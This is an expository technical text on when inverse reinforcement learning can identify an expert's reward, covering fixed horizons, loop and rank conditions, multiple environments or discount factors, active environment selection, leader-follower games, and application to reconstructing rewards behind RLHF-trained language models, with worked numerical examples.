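Kim and colleagues restate the rank condition in terms of loops for problems in which the expert can get from any state-action pair to any other. In these problems, the reward is strongly identifiable at some horizon exactly when the lengths of the loops have no common factor greater than 1. Loops of 2 and 3 steps are enough, and so is one action that leaves the expert where it is, since that is a loop of length 1. A computer can check the condition in time proportional to the number of possible transitions. They advise neuroscientists who want to infer what a mouse values in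 a maze to let the mouse stay in place as one of its actions.

A fixed horizon may not make the reward identifiable if transitions are random. In one counterexample, every action leads to every state with equal probability, and one state has a reward 10 higher than the others. The agent cannot reach that state more often, so it chooses uniformly at random at every step, just as it would if all states had the same reward.

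### Reachability and rank

Cao and colleagues extended the analysis to random outcomes and any known terminal reward. Their argument reduces the problem to one unknown number per state, the value $\upsilon(s)=v_{T-1}(s)$ at the last decision. Taking $g=0$ for simplicity, the last step gives $r(s,a)=\upsilon(s)+\lambda\log\pi_{T-1}(a\mid s)$, so finding $\upsilon$ is enough. Now choose any fixed sequence of actions and work out where it leads on average. Substituting this $r$ into the equations for the earlier steps gives

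$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,\upsilon(s_t)\Big]=v_0(s_0)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\log\frac{\pi_t(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{T-1}(a_t\mid s_t)}\Big].$$

The coefficient of each $\upsilon(s)$ on the left is the expected discounted number of visits to $s$ under the sequence of actions. The only unknown on the right is $v_0(s_0)$. Each sequence of actions therefore gives one linear equation, even if the expert did not follow it, because the formula uses the expert's probabilities for every action.

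Theorem 3 shows that the reward can be identified up to an additive constant only if there is some time at which the expert could be in any state. Theorem 4 adds a rank condition for the case where every state is possible at the last decision. If the matrix of visit counts over all action sequences has rank equal to the number of states, at most one time-invariant reward fits the policy, up to an additive constant. If the rank is lower, the reward is not identified.

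A corollary gives simple cases in which both conditions hold. If actions have deterministic outcomes, the expert can stay in its starting state, and it can reach every state within $d$ steps, then $d+1$ decisions are enough. In the two-state example $d=1$, so two decisions are enough, which agrees with the table. With random outcomes, the same bound holds if each state has as many actions with linearly independent next-state probabilities as it has possible next states.

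### A worked example with three states

Cao and colleagues illustrate the theorem with three states. From A the expert can go to B or C, from B it must go to A, and from C it must go to B. There are two basic loops, A–B–A and A–C–B–A, with lengths 2 and 3. Every state is within one step of A, and for two loops without a common factor the corollary's bound is $d$ plus the product of their lengths, here $1+2\times3=7$ decisions. Starting in A with $\gamma=1$, these three paths have linearly independent visit counts:

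| Path | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–C–B–A–C–B–A | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| A–B–A–C–B–A–B | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| A–B–A–B–A–B–A | 4 | 3 | 0 |

To see the theorem at work, suppose that the expert gains 1 for each decision it makes in C and 0 elsewhere, with $\lambda=1$ and no terminal reward. In A it chooses C with probability 63% at the first decision, 68% at the third, 59% at the fourth, 58% at the fifth, 73% at the sixth and 50% at the seventh. (It cannot be in A at the second.) The figure is 50% at the end because the expert would arrive in C too late to collect anything. Putting the exact probabilities into the formula gives

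$$3\upsilon_A+2\upsilon_B+2\upsilon_C=v_0+0.40,$$
$$3\upsilon_A+3\upsilon_B+\upsilon_C=v_0-0.60,$$
$$4\upsilon_A+3\upsilon_B=v_0-0.91.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $\upsilon_C-\upsilon_B=1.00$, and subtracting the third from the second gives $\upsilon_C-\upsilon_A=0.31$. If $\upsilon_B=0$, the values are 0.69 in A, 0 in B and 1 in C. The 0.69 in A is the bonus for randomness at the last choice, and adding $\log0.5$ removes it. The observer recovers a reward of 1 in C and 0 elsewhere, up to a constant. Without a deadline, the observer would have had only one probability from which to infer four unknown rewards.

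Seven decisions are sufficient here but not necessary, since five already give three independent rows. Four decisions do not, even though the expert could be in any of the three states at the last one. Every path of four decisions from A visits A exactly twice, so adding 5 to all the rewards in A would add 10 to the total reward of every path and leave the expert's behavior unchanged.

### States that recur in a fixed rhythm

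If the loop lengths have a common factor greater than 1, no fixed horizon, however long, is enough to identify the reward up to a constant. The robot on a chequered grid, for example, must move to a neighbouring cell at every step. If it starts on a black cell and makes ten decisions, it makes five on black cells and five on white ones, whichever path it takes. Adding 9 to the reward of every white cell therefore adds 45 to every path and doesn't change the robot's behaviour.

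In general, if $n$ is the largest number that divides the length of every loop, the states fall into $n$ groups that the expert visits in strict rotation. Each group has its own free constant. Cao and colleagues use this construction, together with the lobby example, to prove Theorem 3.

### Testing a problem with linear algebra

Cao and colleagues' rank condition covers all sequences of actions, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. With 4 actions and 15 decisions, about 268 million sequences could give different visit counts. In *Learning True Objectives*, Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues (2024) avoid listing the sequences by keeping all the values $v_t(s)$ as unknowns alongside the rewards. The equation at the start of this section is linear in both. They drop the equations for states that the expert cannot reach at a given time, so a grid of 25 cells with 4 actions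 and 15 decisions gives at most 1,500 equations in 475 unknowns (100 rewards and 375 values).

If this system has no solution, no time-independent reward explains the policy. Otherwise, the reward parts of its solutions form the set of compatible rewards. The differences between compatible rewards come from the solutions of the same system with zeros on the right-hand side, and the reward is strongly identifiable exactly when the only such difference is a constant. These differences depend only on the dynamics, the discount factor, the horizon and the starting states, so an experimenter can test for strong identifiability before collecting any data. Shehab and colleagues also give a test of weak identifiability for random dynamics, which Kim and colleagues had left open.

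They tried the method on a 5 × 5 grid where each move succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise sends the agent at random to a neighbouring cell or leaves it in place. With 15 decisions, the reward was identifiable whichever single cell the agent started from. It was no longer identifiable when they removed the chance of staying in place, as expected from the chequered pattern.

For a different reason, the reward was not fully identified in two other grids. In one, the agent started inside a strip of cells that it could leave but not re-enter. In the other, it started at the bottom of a one-way corridor. The unidentified part of the reward was confined to the strip and the corridor, so an observer would know which cells' inferred rewards might be wrong.

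Shehab and colleagues then restricted the reward in the corridor grid to a weighted sum of two features, the negative distances to a burger joint and to a vehicle charging station. This made the reward identifiable up to an added constant for all four landmark placements they show, and exactly for three of them. Exact recovery is possible when no weighted sum of the features equals a nonzero constant across the grid. If the landmarks stand in opposite corners, the two distances always sum to 8, so the features can produce a constant reward and the added constant cannot be determined.

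These results assume that the policy is known exactly. Shehab and colleagues leave the case of finitely many demonstrations to future work, and a policy that changes at every step takes more data to estimate than a stationary one.

### Text written one token at a time

A language model writes text by choosing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *From r to Q* (2024) describes this as a Markov decision process in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the text with that token appended. The dynamics are therefore known exactly. In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), there is no discounting, and an end-of-text marker leads to a final state with no further reward.

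Although text ends, a fixed horizon does not help identify rewards here, because no text ever recurs. A text that is 40 tokens long can occur at only one time step, so the observer never sees the same state at two different distances from the end. Because there are no loops, Kim and colleagues' condition for identifying individual rewards cannot hold.

Their weaker result does apply. Suppose that a model with $\gamma=1$ chooses its tokens as an entropy-regularized expert would. Let $x$ be the prompt and $y$ a completed response, and set the terminal reward to 0. For a single token $a$ added to a text $s$, the basic equation is $r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-v(sa)$, where $sa$ is the longer text. Adding this up over the tokens of $y$ cancels every value except the first, so the total reward is

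$$R(x,y)=\lambda\log\pi(y\mid x)+v(x).$$

The probability of a response thus determines its total reward up to an additive constant $v(x)$ shared by all responses to the prompt $x$. If the model gives one answer three times as often as another, the more frequent answer's total reward is $\lambda \ln 3 \approx 1.10\lambda$ higher. The observer cannot tell whether the best answer to one prompt has a higher total reward than the best answer to another, but this does not affect what the model writes, because the model has no control over which prompts it receives.

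The rewards of individual tokens remain ambiguous. Suppose a model with $\lambda=1$, asked whether a bridge is safe, answers "Probably safe" 60% of the time, "Probably not" 20% and "Yes" 20%. Treat each word as one token, with the end marker as part of the last word. One compatible reward gives −0.22 for "Probably", then −0.29 for "safe" or −1.39 for "not", and −1.61 for "Yes". Another adds 1 to "Probably" and subtracts 1 from whichever word follows it. Every answer keeps the same total reward, and so the same probability. An observer therefore cannot tell whether the model is rewarded for hedging or for what it writes afterwards. In general, one number can be chosen freely for every unfinished text, including the prompt.

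*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* places all the reward on the last token. This removes the ambiguity except for $v(x)$, but behaviour cannot confirm the assumption, just as it cannot confirm the reward of a reference action. The same problem arises when models of token-level reward learn from comparisons of whole responses. *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (2025) scores a response by the average of its token rewards. One can move reward from one token to the next without changing any response's average, so the comparisons alone do not determine how to divide the reward among tokens.

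Even the total reward is less certain in a conversation, because the user's replies are random and the model does not control them. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's version of the sum has an extra term for random transitions, equal to the value of the state that occurs minus the average value expected before the transition. Each possible reply can therefore add its own arbitrary constant to the total, as a new prompt does, as long as the rewards of the model's preceding tokens offset the average change.

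### Inferring the reward behind a trained language model

Enough people now apply IRL to language models to support a survey, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025). One use is to examine what a model learned from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons of responses and then train the language model to score well on it. They usually also penalize the model for straying from a baseline model $\pi_0$, with some strength $\beta$. This penalty takes the place of the bonus for randomness, and the optimal policy satisfies

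$$R(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\text{a constant for each prompt}.$$

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, start from this relation but leave $\beta$ out of the formula for the reward. For each prompt, they take one response from the trained model and several from the baseline, and train a network to give the trained model's response the highest score. Adding the same number to all the scores for one prompt does not change the training objective, so the objective does not determine the constant.

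They acknowledge that many rewards can induce the same policy, but argue that they only need one that faithfully explains how the model's behaviour changed, not the exact one used in training. To test this, they trained Llama-2-7B with five known reward models and compared each with its reconstruction. The rank correlations in the results table are between 0.81 and 0.89, although the paper's introduction gives them as at least 0.89 throughout. They also trained a new model from the same baseline on the reconstructed reward. GPT-4, as judge, preferred the new model's answers to the original model's 46 to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

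This second test measures imitation, so every compatible reward would pass it if training were perfect. The correlations are more informative because they compare the rewards directly, but a rank correlation cannot detect an error of scale.

Beigi and colleagues next break the reconstructed reward into features and look for those that contribute unusually much to a small set of known bad responses, such as needlessly long ones. If these responses answer different kinds of prompt from the comparison set, a feature could stand out because of the free constants that the network happened to assign to those prompts. Comparing good and bad responses to the same prompt would avoid this.

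*Learning from Failures* (2025) treats non-identifiability as a central limitation of IRL and criticizes methods that weight all preference pairs equally. It gives failures a special role in the learning objective and claims provable gains in identifiability. However, if each pair compares two responses to the same prompt, no weighting can recover a constant added to the rewards of all responses to that prompt, because the constant cancels in every pair. Extra weight on informative cases can still make better use of limited data.

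## Observing the same reward under several dynamics or discount factors

A deadline narrows down the reward because the expert faces similar choices with different amounts of time left. In a task that never ends, an observer can get the same kind of contrast by watching behavior under the same reward in two settings with different dynamics or discount factors.

The walk home shows why this helps. Let $\lambda=1$, let $x$ be the woman's liking for Mill Street itself compared with Park Street, and let $y$ be the discounted pleasure of reaching the bakery. While the bakery stands on Mill Street, she takes that street 73% of the time, so her log odds of taking it are $x+y=1$. After the bakery moves to Park Street, her log odds of taking Mill Street are $x-y$. If she still takes it 73% of the time, then $x=1$ and $y=0$, and she is the tree lover. If the figure drops to 27%, then $x=0$ and $y=1$,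 and she is the bread lover. If it drops to 50%, she likes the trees and the bread equally.

### Solving for the value function

Suppose two experts have the same reward $r$ and the same $\lambda$, but different discount factors $\gamma_1,\gamma_2$ or transition probabilities $T^1,T^2$. Theorem 1 gives an expression for $r$ from each expert's policy, and the two expressions must be equal:

$$\lambda\log\pi_1(a\mid s)-\gamma_1\sum_{s'}T^1(s'\mid s,a)\,v_1(s')+v_1(s)=\lambda\log\pi_2(a\mid s)-\gamma_2\sum_{s'}T^2(s'\mid s,a)\,v_2(s')+v_2(s).$$

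The equation is linear in the value functions $v_1$ and $v_2$, which are the only unknowns. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 equations in 200 unknowns. Observing one expert does not constrain its value function at all, but observing a second expert can determine it.

In the two-state example, the first expert has $\gamma=0.5$ and stays in A with probability 0.8 and in B with probability 0.5. Suppose the far-sighted reward is the true one, and a second expert has the same reward but $\gamma=0$. Like an expert making its last decision before a deadline, the second expert stays with probability 0.60 in A and 0.73 in B. Its log odds of staying, 0.39 and 1.00, are the differences in immediate reward. The first expert's log odds combine these differences with the discounted value of the next state:

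$$\text{in A: }\ \log\frac{0.8}{0.2}=0.39+0.5\,[v(A)-v(B)],\qquad \text{in B: }\ \log\frac{0.5}{0.5}=1.00-0.5\,[v(A)-v(B)].$$

Both equations give $v(A)-v(B)=2$, and Theorem 1 then determines all four rewards up to a constant. If the short-sighted reward were the true one, the second expert would stay with probabilities 0.80 and 0.50, and both equations would give a difference of 0.

Changing the dynamics works too. Suppose the second expert also has $\gamma=0.5$, but the door out of A is locked. The expert then chooses to stay in A 60% of the time, which gives the first equation again.

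### A rank test for two environments

Two environments can be too similar for this to work. A change to the reward remains hidden from both experts if it is a potential-shaping term in both environments, which means that some functions $w_1$ and $w_2$ satisfy

$$w_1(s)-\gamma_1\sum_{s'}T^1(s'\mid s,a)\,w_1(s')=w_2(s)-\gamma_2\sum_{s'}T^2(s'\mid s,a)\,w_2(s')\qquad\text{for all }s,a.$$

Constant functions always satisfy the equation above, because adding a constant to every reward never changes a decision. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if there are no other solutions. They prove (Theorem 2) that in this case either no reward fits both experts' policies, or the reward that does is unique up to a constant. This follows because any two solutions for the experts' value functions differ by a pair $w_1,w_2$ that satisfies the equation, so they differ only by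 constants.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this condition into one that a computer can check directly. Write $T^i_a$ for the transition matrix of action $a$ in environment $i$, and stack one block of rows for each action:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_1}&-(I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_1})\\ \vdots&\vdots\\ I-\gamma_1T^1_{a_{|A|}}&-(I-\gamma_2T^2_{a_{|A|}})\end{pmatrix}.$$

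The observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if $M$ has rank $2|S|-1$. This is one less than its number of columns because the constant cannot be determined. In the two-state example, $M$ is a 4 × 4 matrix with rank 3, as required. Each further expert adds $|S|$ unknown values, so three experts need a rank of $3|S|-1$. Because $M$ does not depend on the policies, the observer can check its rank before observing any expert.

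Rolland and colleagues generated random transition matrices with 18 states and 5 actions. The rank was 35, the required $2\times18-1$, for all 100 random seeds, so two unrelated environments seem to be enough as a rule. They then tested two much more similar environments. In both, an agent on a 10 × 10 grid chooses to go up, down, left or right, but sometimes moves to a random neighbouring cell instead. This happened 40% of the time in one environment and 20% in the other, with $\gamma=0.9$ in both. The condition still held, and the method recovered the reward up to a constant. A state-only method could not have done so, because the true reward included a different penalty for each direction, from 0 for up to 30 for right.

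When the policies are estimated from a finite record, the equations must not only pass the test but also be well conditioned. Cao and colleagues measure conditioning by the ratio of the largest singular value of $M$ to the second smallest. Suppose the second expert in the two-state example has $\gamma=0.49$ instead of 0. It stays in A 79.6% of the time and in B 50.6%, almost exactly like the first expert. The rank is still 3, so the exact probabilities still give a value difference of 2. But if the observer overestimates the 79.6% by one percentage point, the least-squares solution gives a difference of −0.2. With $\gamma=0$, an error of the same size changes the answer only to 1.96.

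Rolland and colleagues show that the same rank condition applies if any strongly convex penalty on the policy replaces the entropy bonus. The condition does not cover perfect experts, or experts who take the best action except for an occasional random one, because we can't tell from their choices how much better one action is than another.

### Changing only the discount factor

If both experts face the same dynamics and differ only in patience, the condition becomes simpler. Rearranging the equation for hidden changes, with $T^1=T^2=T$, gives

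$$w_1(s)-w_2(s)=\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[\gamma_1w_1(s')-\gamma_2w_2(s')\big]\qquad\text{for all }s,a.$$

The left-hand side does not depend on the action, so the function in brackets must have the same expected value at the next step whatever action the expert takes. If only constant functions have this property, the reward is unique up to a constant, and Rolland and colleagues prove that the converse is also true. They point out that a single expert identifies a state-only reward under exactly the same condition. Here, however, the observer does not have to assume that the reward is state-only.

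The robot on the chequered grid fails this test, as it failed the earlier ones, because it has no control over the colour of its next cell, whatever its discount factor. On Rolland and colleagues' grid, an agent that tries to move off the edge stays where it is, so its action there can affect the colour of its next cell. Two experts with different discount factors were enough to recover the reward on that grid.

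Cao and colleagues tried the same idea on the 10-state, 5-action problem where their algorithm had found wrong rewards from a single expert's exact policy. They added the policy of a second expert with the same reward but $\gamma=0.25$ instead of 0.95. From all six random starting points, the algorithm recovered the true reward up to a constant, with numerical errors about ten times smaller than before.

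For quadratic rewards, a second discount factor is enough in problems like the heated room. A person with $\gamma=0.9$ who corrects half of any deviation could have the reward $-0.31s^2-0.5a^2$ or could like following that rule. With $\gamma=0.5$, someone with the first reward corrects only 32% of the deviation because they care less about future discomfort, while someone who likes following the rule still corrects 50%. Cao and colleagues prove this result for linear systems in which one control steers one state variable, with normally distributed noise, provided the observer knows the reward is quadratic.

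### Variables that the expert cannot influence

Some parts of a reward remain hidden no matter how many environments the observer uses. Suppose the woman's reward also depends on whether it is raining. Adding 5 to all of her rewards on rainy evenings raises her expected total by an amount that depends only on the weather, so it changes none of her choices. Moving her to a drier city changes how often it rains but gives her no control over the weather. An observer can learn that rain makes her prefer Mill Street, which has more shelter, but not whether she likes rainy evenings.

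Rolland and colleagues prove this for any variable whose next value depends only on its own current value, and not on the action or the rest of the state. Economists call such variables exogenous. The variable may affect everything else and may behave differently in each environment, but each of its values still has its own free constant. This is a serious restriction in practice, because models of real decisions include exogenous variables such as weather, customer demand and market prices.

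In one experiment by Rolland and colleagues, a wind pushes the agent one extra step on a grid, in one of four directions chosen at random at each step. The state includes the wind direction, which makes 400 states. Adding experts who faced different wind distributions reduced the ambiguity until there were four experts, but not beyond that. Rolland and colleagues conjecture that this number reflects the number of wind directions. In their transfer test, the remaining ambiguity no longer affected predictions for other wind distributions.

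The other example is a standard model of a firm's investment. The state is the firm's capital and a productivity level that fluctuates on its own, each with 20 possible values, and the action is one of 20 rates of investment. The two environments differed in how much productivity fluctuates. Identification requires a rank of 799, but the actual rank was 552. Of the 248 free numbers that remain, the 20 productivity values account for only 20. At least some of the others arise because capital behaves the same way in both environments. Potential shaping with any function of capital alone therefore changes the reward identically in both, and neither expert's behavior reveals it.

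The ambiguity can be smaller when the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known, independent features. Rolland and colleagues add the feature values to the matrix as $d$ columns, and a second block of rows links them to the first expert's values. The weights are exactly identifiable if the new matrix has full rank, $2|S|+d$. If some weighted sum of the features is constant, the rank can be at most $2|S|+d-1$, and the reward is identifiable up to a constant if the matrix reaches that rank.

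In the investment model, the features are the firm's output, its capital after depreciation and its investment, with true weights of 1, 1 and −1. The rank with these features was 803, the maximum, and the method recovered the weights exactly.

This result seems to depend on how the experiment rounds capital to 20 levels. In the model, next period's capital $k'$ is capital after depreciation plus investment. The shaping term $k-\gamma k'$ is therefore a weighted sum of the second and third features, and it is the same in both environments. With $\gamma=0.9$ and 10% depreciation, a firm with weights of 1, 1.21 and −1.9 would invest exactly like a firm with weights of 1, 1 and −1, however much productivity fluctuates. Observing two firms with different discount factors would distinguish these two sets of weights.

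### Choosing environments on purpose

Some environments reveal much more than others, so an observer who can choose among them should do so. This matters most with a perfect expert, who reveals only a ranking in each environment. In the earlier example with three states, the expert always goes to A and stays there, which leaves B and C unranked. Blocking A shows whether the expert prefers B or C.

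The observer can then measure the strength of the preference. Offer the expert a choice between B for certain and a lottery that leads to A with probability $p$ and to C otherwise, with the expert staying wherever it lands. It takes the lottery when $p$ is greater than

$$\frac{R(B)-R(C)}{R(A)-R(C)}.$$

If the expert accepts at $p=0.5$ and refuses at $p=0.25$, the ratio lies between 0.25 and 0.5. Each well-chosen offer halves the interval, so ten offers determine the ratio to within a thousandth. A perfect expert's choices can reveal only this ratio.

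Amin and Singh's 2016 result for well-chosen environments is of this kind. Their 2017 paper with Jiang, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows that a learner that chooses the tasks can identify the reward if it sees the expert's whole policy in each one. The paper also bounds the number of mistakes the learner makes when an adversary chooses the tasks.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) consider a more realistic case in which the learner sees only a few demonstrations in each environment. Their motivation is that demonstrations are expensive. A robotics laboratory can easily change the friction or mass of an object, but it needs a skilled operator for each demonstration.

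The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the learner has a fixed list of environments. In each round, the learner picks an environment, sees $m$ demonstrations from an entropy-regularized expert acting for a fixed number of steps, and updates its estimate of the weights. Its goal is a reward that works in every environment on the list. The loss in one environment is how much less the best policy for the learned reward earns than the expert's policy, under the true reward plus the entropy bonus. The learner's error is the largest such loss across the list.

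To decide where to look next, the algorithm measures how strongly the expert's behaviour in an environment $P$ would react to a change in the weights. Let $H_P$ be the matrix of second derivatives, with respect to the weights, of the best achievable total in $P$. For a change of weights in the direction $u$, the number $u^\top H_P u$ is large if the expert's behaviour would change a lot, and zero if the change is a shaping term or affects only states that the expert cannot reach. Adding up these matrices over the first $k$ rounds gives $H_k$, the information collected so far. The information gain of an environment is then

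$$g_k(P)=\max_u\frac{u^\top H_P\,u}{u^\top H_k\,u},$$

where $u$ ranges over the directions that at least one environment on the list can reveal. A gain of 1 means that there is some direction about which one more round in $P$ would reveal as much as all previous rounds together. Villin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the shortfall in $P$ is at most $g_k(P)$ times a number that is the same for every environment. The environment with the largest gain is therefore also the one with the weakest guarantee, and the algorithm asks for the next demonstration there.

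The matrices depend on the true weights, which the learner does not know. The algorithm therefore starts with a warm-up that cycles through all the environments until the estimated weights are close enough to the true ones to make the estimated gains reliable.

If the warm-up takes up at most half of the $n$ rounds and $m$ is not too large, the worst shortfall after $n$ rounds is of order

$$\frac{d_\star\,d_U}{nm},$$

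ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $d_U$ is the number of independent directions that the list can reveal, and $d_\star$ is a similar number that also reflects how noisy the demonstrations are. Doubling the number of demonstrations halves the bound. The length of the list affects only the warm-up, whereas the comparable bound for a learner that keeps cycling has the length of the list in place of $d_U$. For an environment that is not on the list there is an extra error, which depends on the directions that no listed environment reveals and which more demonstrations cannot reduce.

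Villin and colleagues tested the method with simulated experts on random problems with 20 states and 5 actions. Each method learned from 100 demonstrations in a list of 10 environments, and they then measured its worst shortfall in 1,000 new environments. In one kind of list, all the environments differed from each other to a similar degree, while in the other, some were close to each other and others were isolated. The table gives the shortfall multiplied by 100.

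| Method | Evenly varied list | Unevenly varied list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then active choice | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design (Buening and colleagues) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Cycling through the list | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in a single environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying the expert in a single environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Buening and colleagues' 2024 method picks the environment where the current reward estimate is expected to do worst. The choice of environment made a clear difference only when the list of environments was not evenly varied. IRL in a single environment did worse than copying the expert there, so a reward inferred from one environment had no advantage in transfer. The benefit of active choice over cycling through the list in these problems is an experimental finding. The theorem probably does not guarantee it, because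 a list of 10 environments is shorter than the number of directions it reveals.

The second test used lists of 100 small mazes with three goals of different value. Active choice without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to match what cycling achieved with 100, and the version with a warm-up caught up after about 60. The method often chose unsolvable mazes. When walls cut off every goal but left the rest of the maze open, the expert wandered at random, which showed that all the cells it could reach were equally rewarding. A successful run to a goal would have given less information about those cells.

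The guarantee does not cover the version that did best in both tests, which skips the warm-up. The learner cannot compute the required length of the warm-up, so Villin and colleagues set it to a third of the budget. They call the warm-up conservative and leave closing the gap between theory and practice to future work. All the environments were small enough to solve exactly, and the expert's $\lambda$ was known.

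### When the other player is part of the environment

In a game, each player's situation depends on what the others do, so one player can change another's environment by changing its own policy. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study this in games with a leader and a follower. The leader commits to a policy $\mu$, which gives the probability of each of its actions $a$, and the follower then responds with an action $b$. If the follower is entropy-regularized with reward $r(a,b)$, it chooses $b$ with probability proportional to

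$$\exp\Big(\frac1\lambda\sum_a\mu(a)\,r(a,b)\Big).$$

The follower's response therefore depends on its reward only through the reward's average over the leader's actions, weighted by the leader's policy. Averaging over next states, weighted by the transition probabilities, likewise hides how a reward depends on the next state when transitions are random.

Suppose a ranger patrols either the north or the south of a reserve, and a poacher with $\lambda=1$ chooses where to hunt. Hunting in the north is worth $g$ more to the poacher than hunting in the south, and meeting the ranger reduces the poacher's reward by $c$. If the ranger patrols the north with probability $p$, the poacher's log odds of going north are $g-c(2p-1)$. When the ranger splits the time equally, the risk is the same on both sides, so a poacher with $g=1$ goes north 73% of the time whether $c$ is 0 or 4. If the ranger then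 moves permanently to the north, the poacher with $c=0$ still goes there 73% of the time, but the one with $c=4$ goes only 5% of the time. Observing the poacher under any single value of $p$ gives only one equation for $g$ and $c$, but observing the poacher under two different values determines both.

Bergerault and colleagues show that, for rewards with $d$ features, a fixed leader policy identifies the feature weights only if the follower has more than $d$ actions and the average features of those actions differ in enough independent ways. The remaining ambiguity can cause a loss for the leader, who may earn less by planning against the inferred reward than against the true one. They prove that in some games, no algorithm that observes the follower's response to one fixed policy can guarantee, with probability above one half, that this loss will fall below a certain positive level, even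 with unlimited data.

Their remedy is for the leader to vary its policy to learn. Their algorithm fits the follower's weights by maximum likelihood and chooses policies whose responses should be informative. After $K$ responses, the leader's loss is of order $d/\sqrt K$, up to logarithmic factors. They prove that for some games no algorithm can do better than order $\sqrt{d/K}$, so the dependence on $K$ is the best possible. Halving the loss takes four times as many responses, whereas in Villin and colleagues' single-agent problem it takes twice as many demonstrations. The theory covers games in which each player makes one choice per round and nothing carries over to the next.

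### Does the reward stay the same?

Everything so far assumes that the reward is the same in each environment. Theorem 2 gives a partial test of this assumption, since it allows for there being no reward that fits both policies. With 100 states and 4 actions, two policies have 600 independent parameters, while a reward has only 399 apart from an additive constant. The two policies must therefore satisfy 201 conditions if they come from a common reward.

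In the two-state example, the only condition is that the equations for A and B give the same value difference. If the second expert stayed 60% of the time in A but 50% in B, the equation for A would give 2 and the one for B would give 0. The observer would then know that some assumption was wrong, though not which one. The experts might have different rewards, or the second might be noisier. For example, an expert with the far-sighted reward, $\gamma=0$ and $\lambda=2$ would stay 55% of the time in A and 62% in B. An observer who assumed $\lambda=1$ would get differences of 2.39 from A and 1.00 from B.

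The test can also miss changes in the reward. Suppose the woman starts out as the bread lover, with $x=0$ and $y=1$, and goes on a diet at about the time the bakery moves. She now has no reason to prefer either street and takes each half the time. The observer, who thinks her tastes are unchanged, solves $x+y=1$ and $x-y=0$ and concludes that she likes trees and bread equally. The fit is perfect because there are two equations and two unknowns. A third observation could expose the error. If the bakery closed for good, the observer would predict from the inferred reward that she takes Mill Street 62% of the time, but she would take it 50% of the time.

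The reward $r(s,a)$ in these results averages over outcomes, so if the expert's true reward depends on the outcome, $r(s,a)$ changes with the transition probabilities even when the expert's preferences stay the same. Suppose a robot uses one unit of energy each time its wheels grip and none when they slip. If they slip 10% of the time on a dry floor and half the time on ice, a move uses 0.9 units on average on the dry floor and 0.5 on ice. The two-environment equations do not apply because $r(s,a)$ differs between the two surfaces, even though each grip uses the same energy on both. Including in the state whether the wheels have just gripped would solve this problem, because the energy used would then depend only on the state.

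If the reward can depend arbitrarily on the next state, varying only the dynamics can never identify it up to a constant, because potential shaping does not change decisions in any environment with the same discount factor. Theorem 2 avoids this problem only because a reward $r(s,a)$ cannot depend on $s'$. The remaining ambiguity does not affect predictions for new dynamics if the discount factor stays the same.

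It can also be hard to find two experts with the same reward, because people who differ in patience or live in different places may well differ in their tastes. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one expert in an environment that changes over time, which they consider especially relevant to economics and finance. The expert's reward is then more likely to stay the same, but the equations hold only if the expert acts as if each set of conditions will last forever. A firm that expects interest rates to rise next year will invest differently today, so its behaviour will not be what would be optimal if rates stayed forever at either today's level or next year's.

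## Known labels: learning a cost when the task has steps

So far, the expert's reward has depended on its current state, its action and sometimes the next state. Many tasks do not fit this pattern, because the right action depends on what the expert has already done. Someone who needs a key should walk towards it until they have it and then walk the other way, even if they pass through the same spot both times.

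### Key, door and goal

Suppose three rooms lie in a row, with a key room on the left, a hall in the middle and a goal room on the right. The door between the hall and the goal room has an alarm instead of a lock. A robot can walk through the door at any time, but completes the task only if it enters the goal room with the key, which it picks up when it enters the key room. It starts in the hall and can go left or right. Each move costs 1, even if the robot bumps into an end wall, and there is no discounting because the task ends. The robot is Boltzmann-rational with a randomness weight of 1.

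| Situation | Cheapest remaining cost | Goes left | Goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, no key | 3 | 88% | 12% |
| Key room, with key | 2 | 27% | 73% |
| Hall, with key | 1 | 12% | 88% |
| Goal room, no key | 4 | 73% | 27% |

The expert visits the hall an average of 1.14 times per run without the key and 1.14 times with it, so an observer who records only rooms sees it go left from the hall exactly half the time. Some reward on rooms and actions fits this observed policy perfectly, since such a reward exists for any policy with positive probabilities. But a robot trained on that reward would go through the door without the key on its first move half the time, compared with 12% for the expert.

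Knowing whether the robot has the key would solve the problem. In a larger task, the observer has to know which events matter and how they combine. Labels identify the events, and a task automaton combines them by reading the labels and recording how far the task has progressed.

### A task rule learned from scored runs

Wang and Atanasov (2021), in *WFA-IRL*, take the labels as known and learn both the automaton and the cost. Their model is a labelled MDP, which consists of

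- finite sets of states $x$ and actions $u$, and a starting state $x_0$,
- a transition function $f(x,u)$ that gives the next state with certainty,
- a cost $c(x,u)\ge0$,
- a set of statements that can be true or false, such as "the key is picked up", and
- a labelling function $\ell(x,u)$ that gives the set of statements that are true during a transition.

The observer knows $f$ and $\ell$ but not $c$. A run through the rooms produces a sequence of labels, called a word. The label $k$ marks entering the key room, and $g$ marks entering the goal room. With unlabeled moves left out, the shortest successful run gives the word $kg$.

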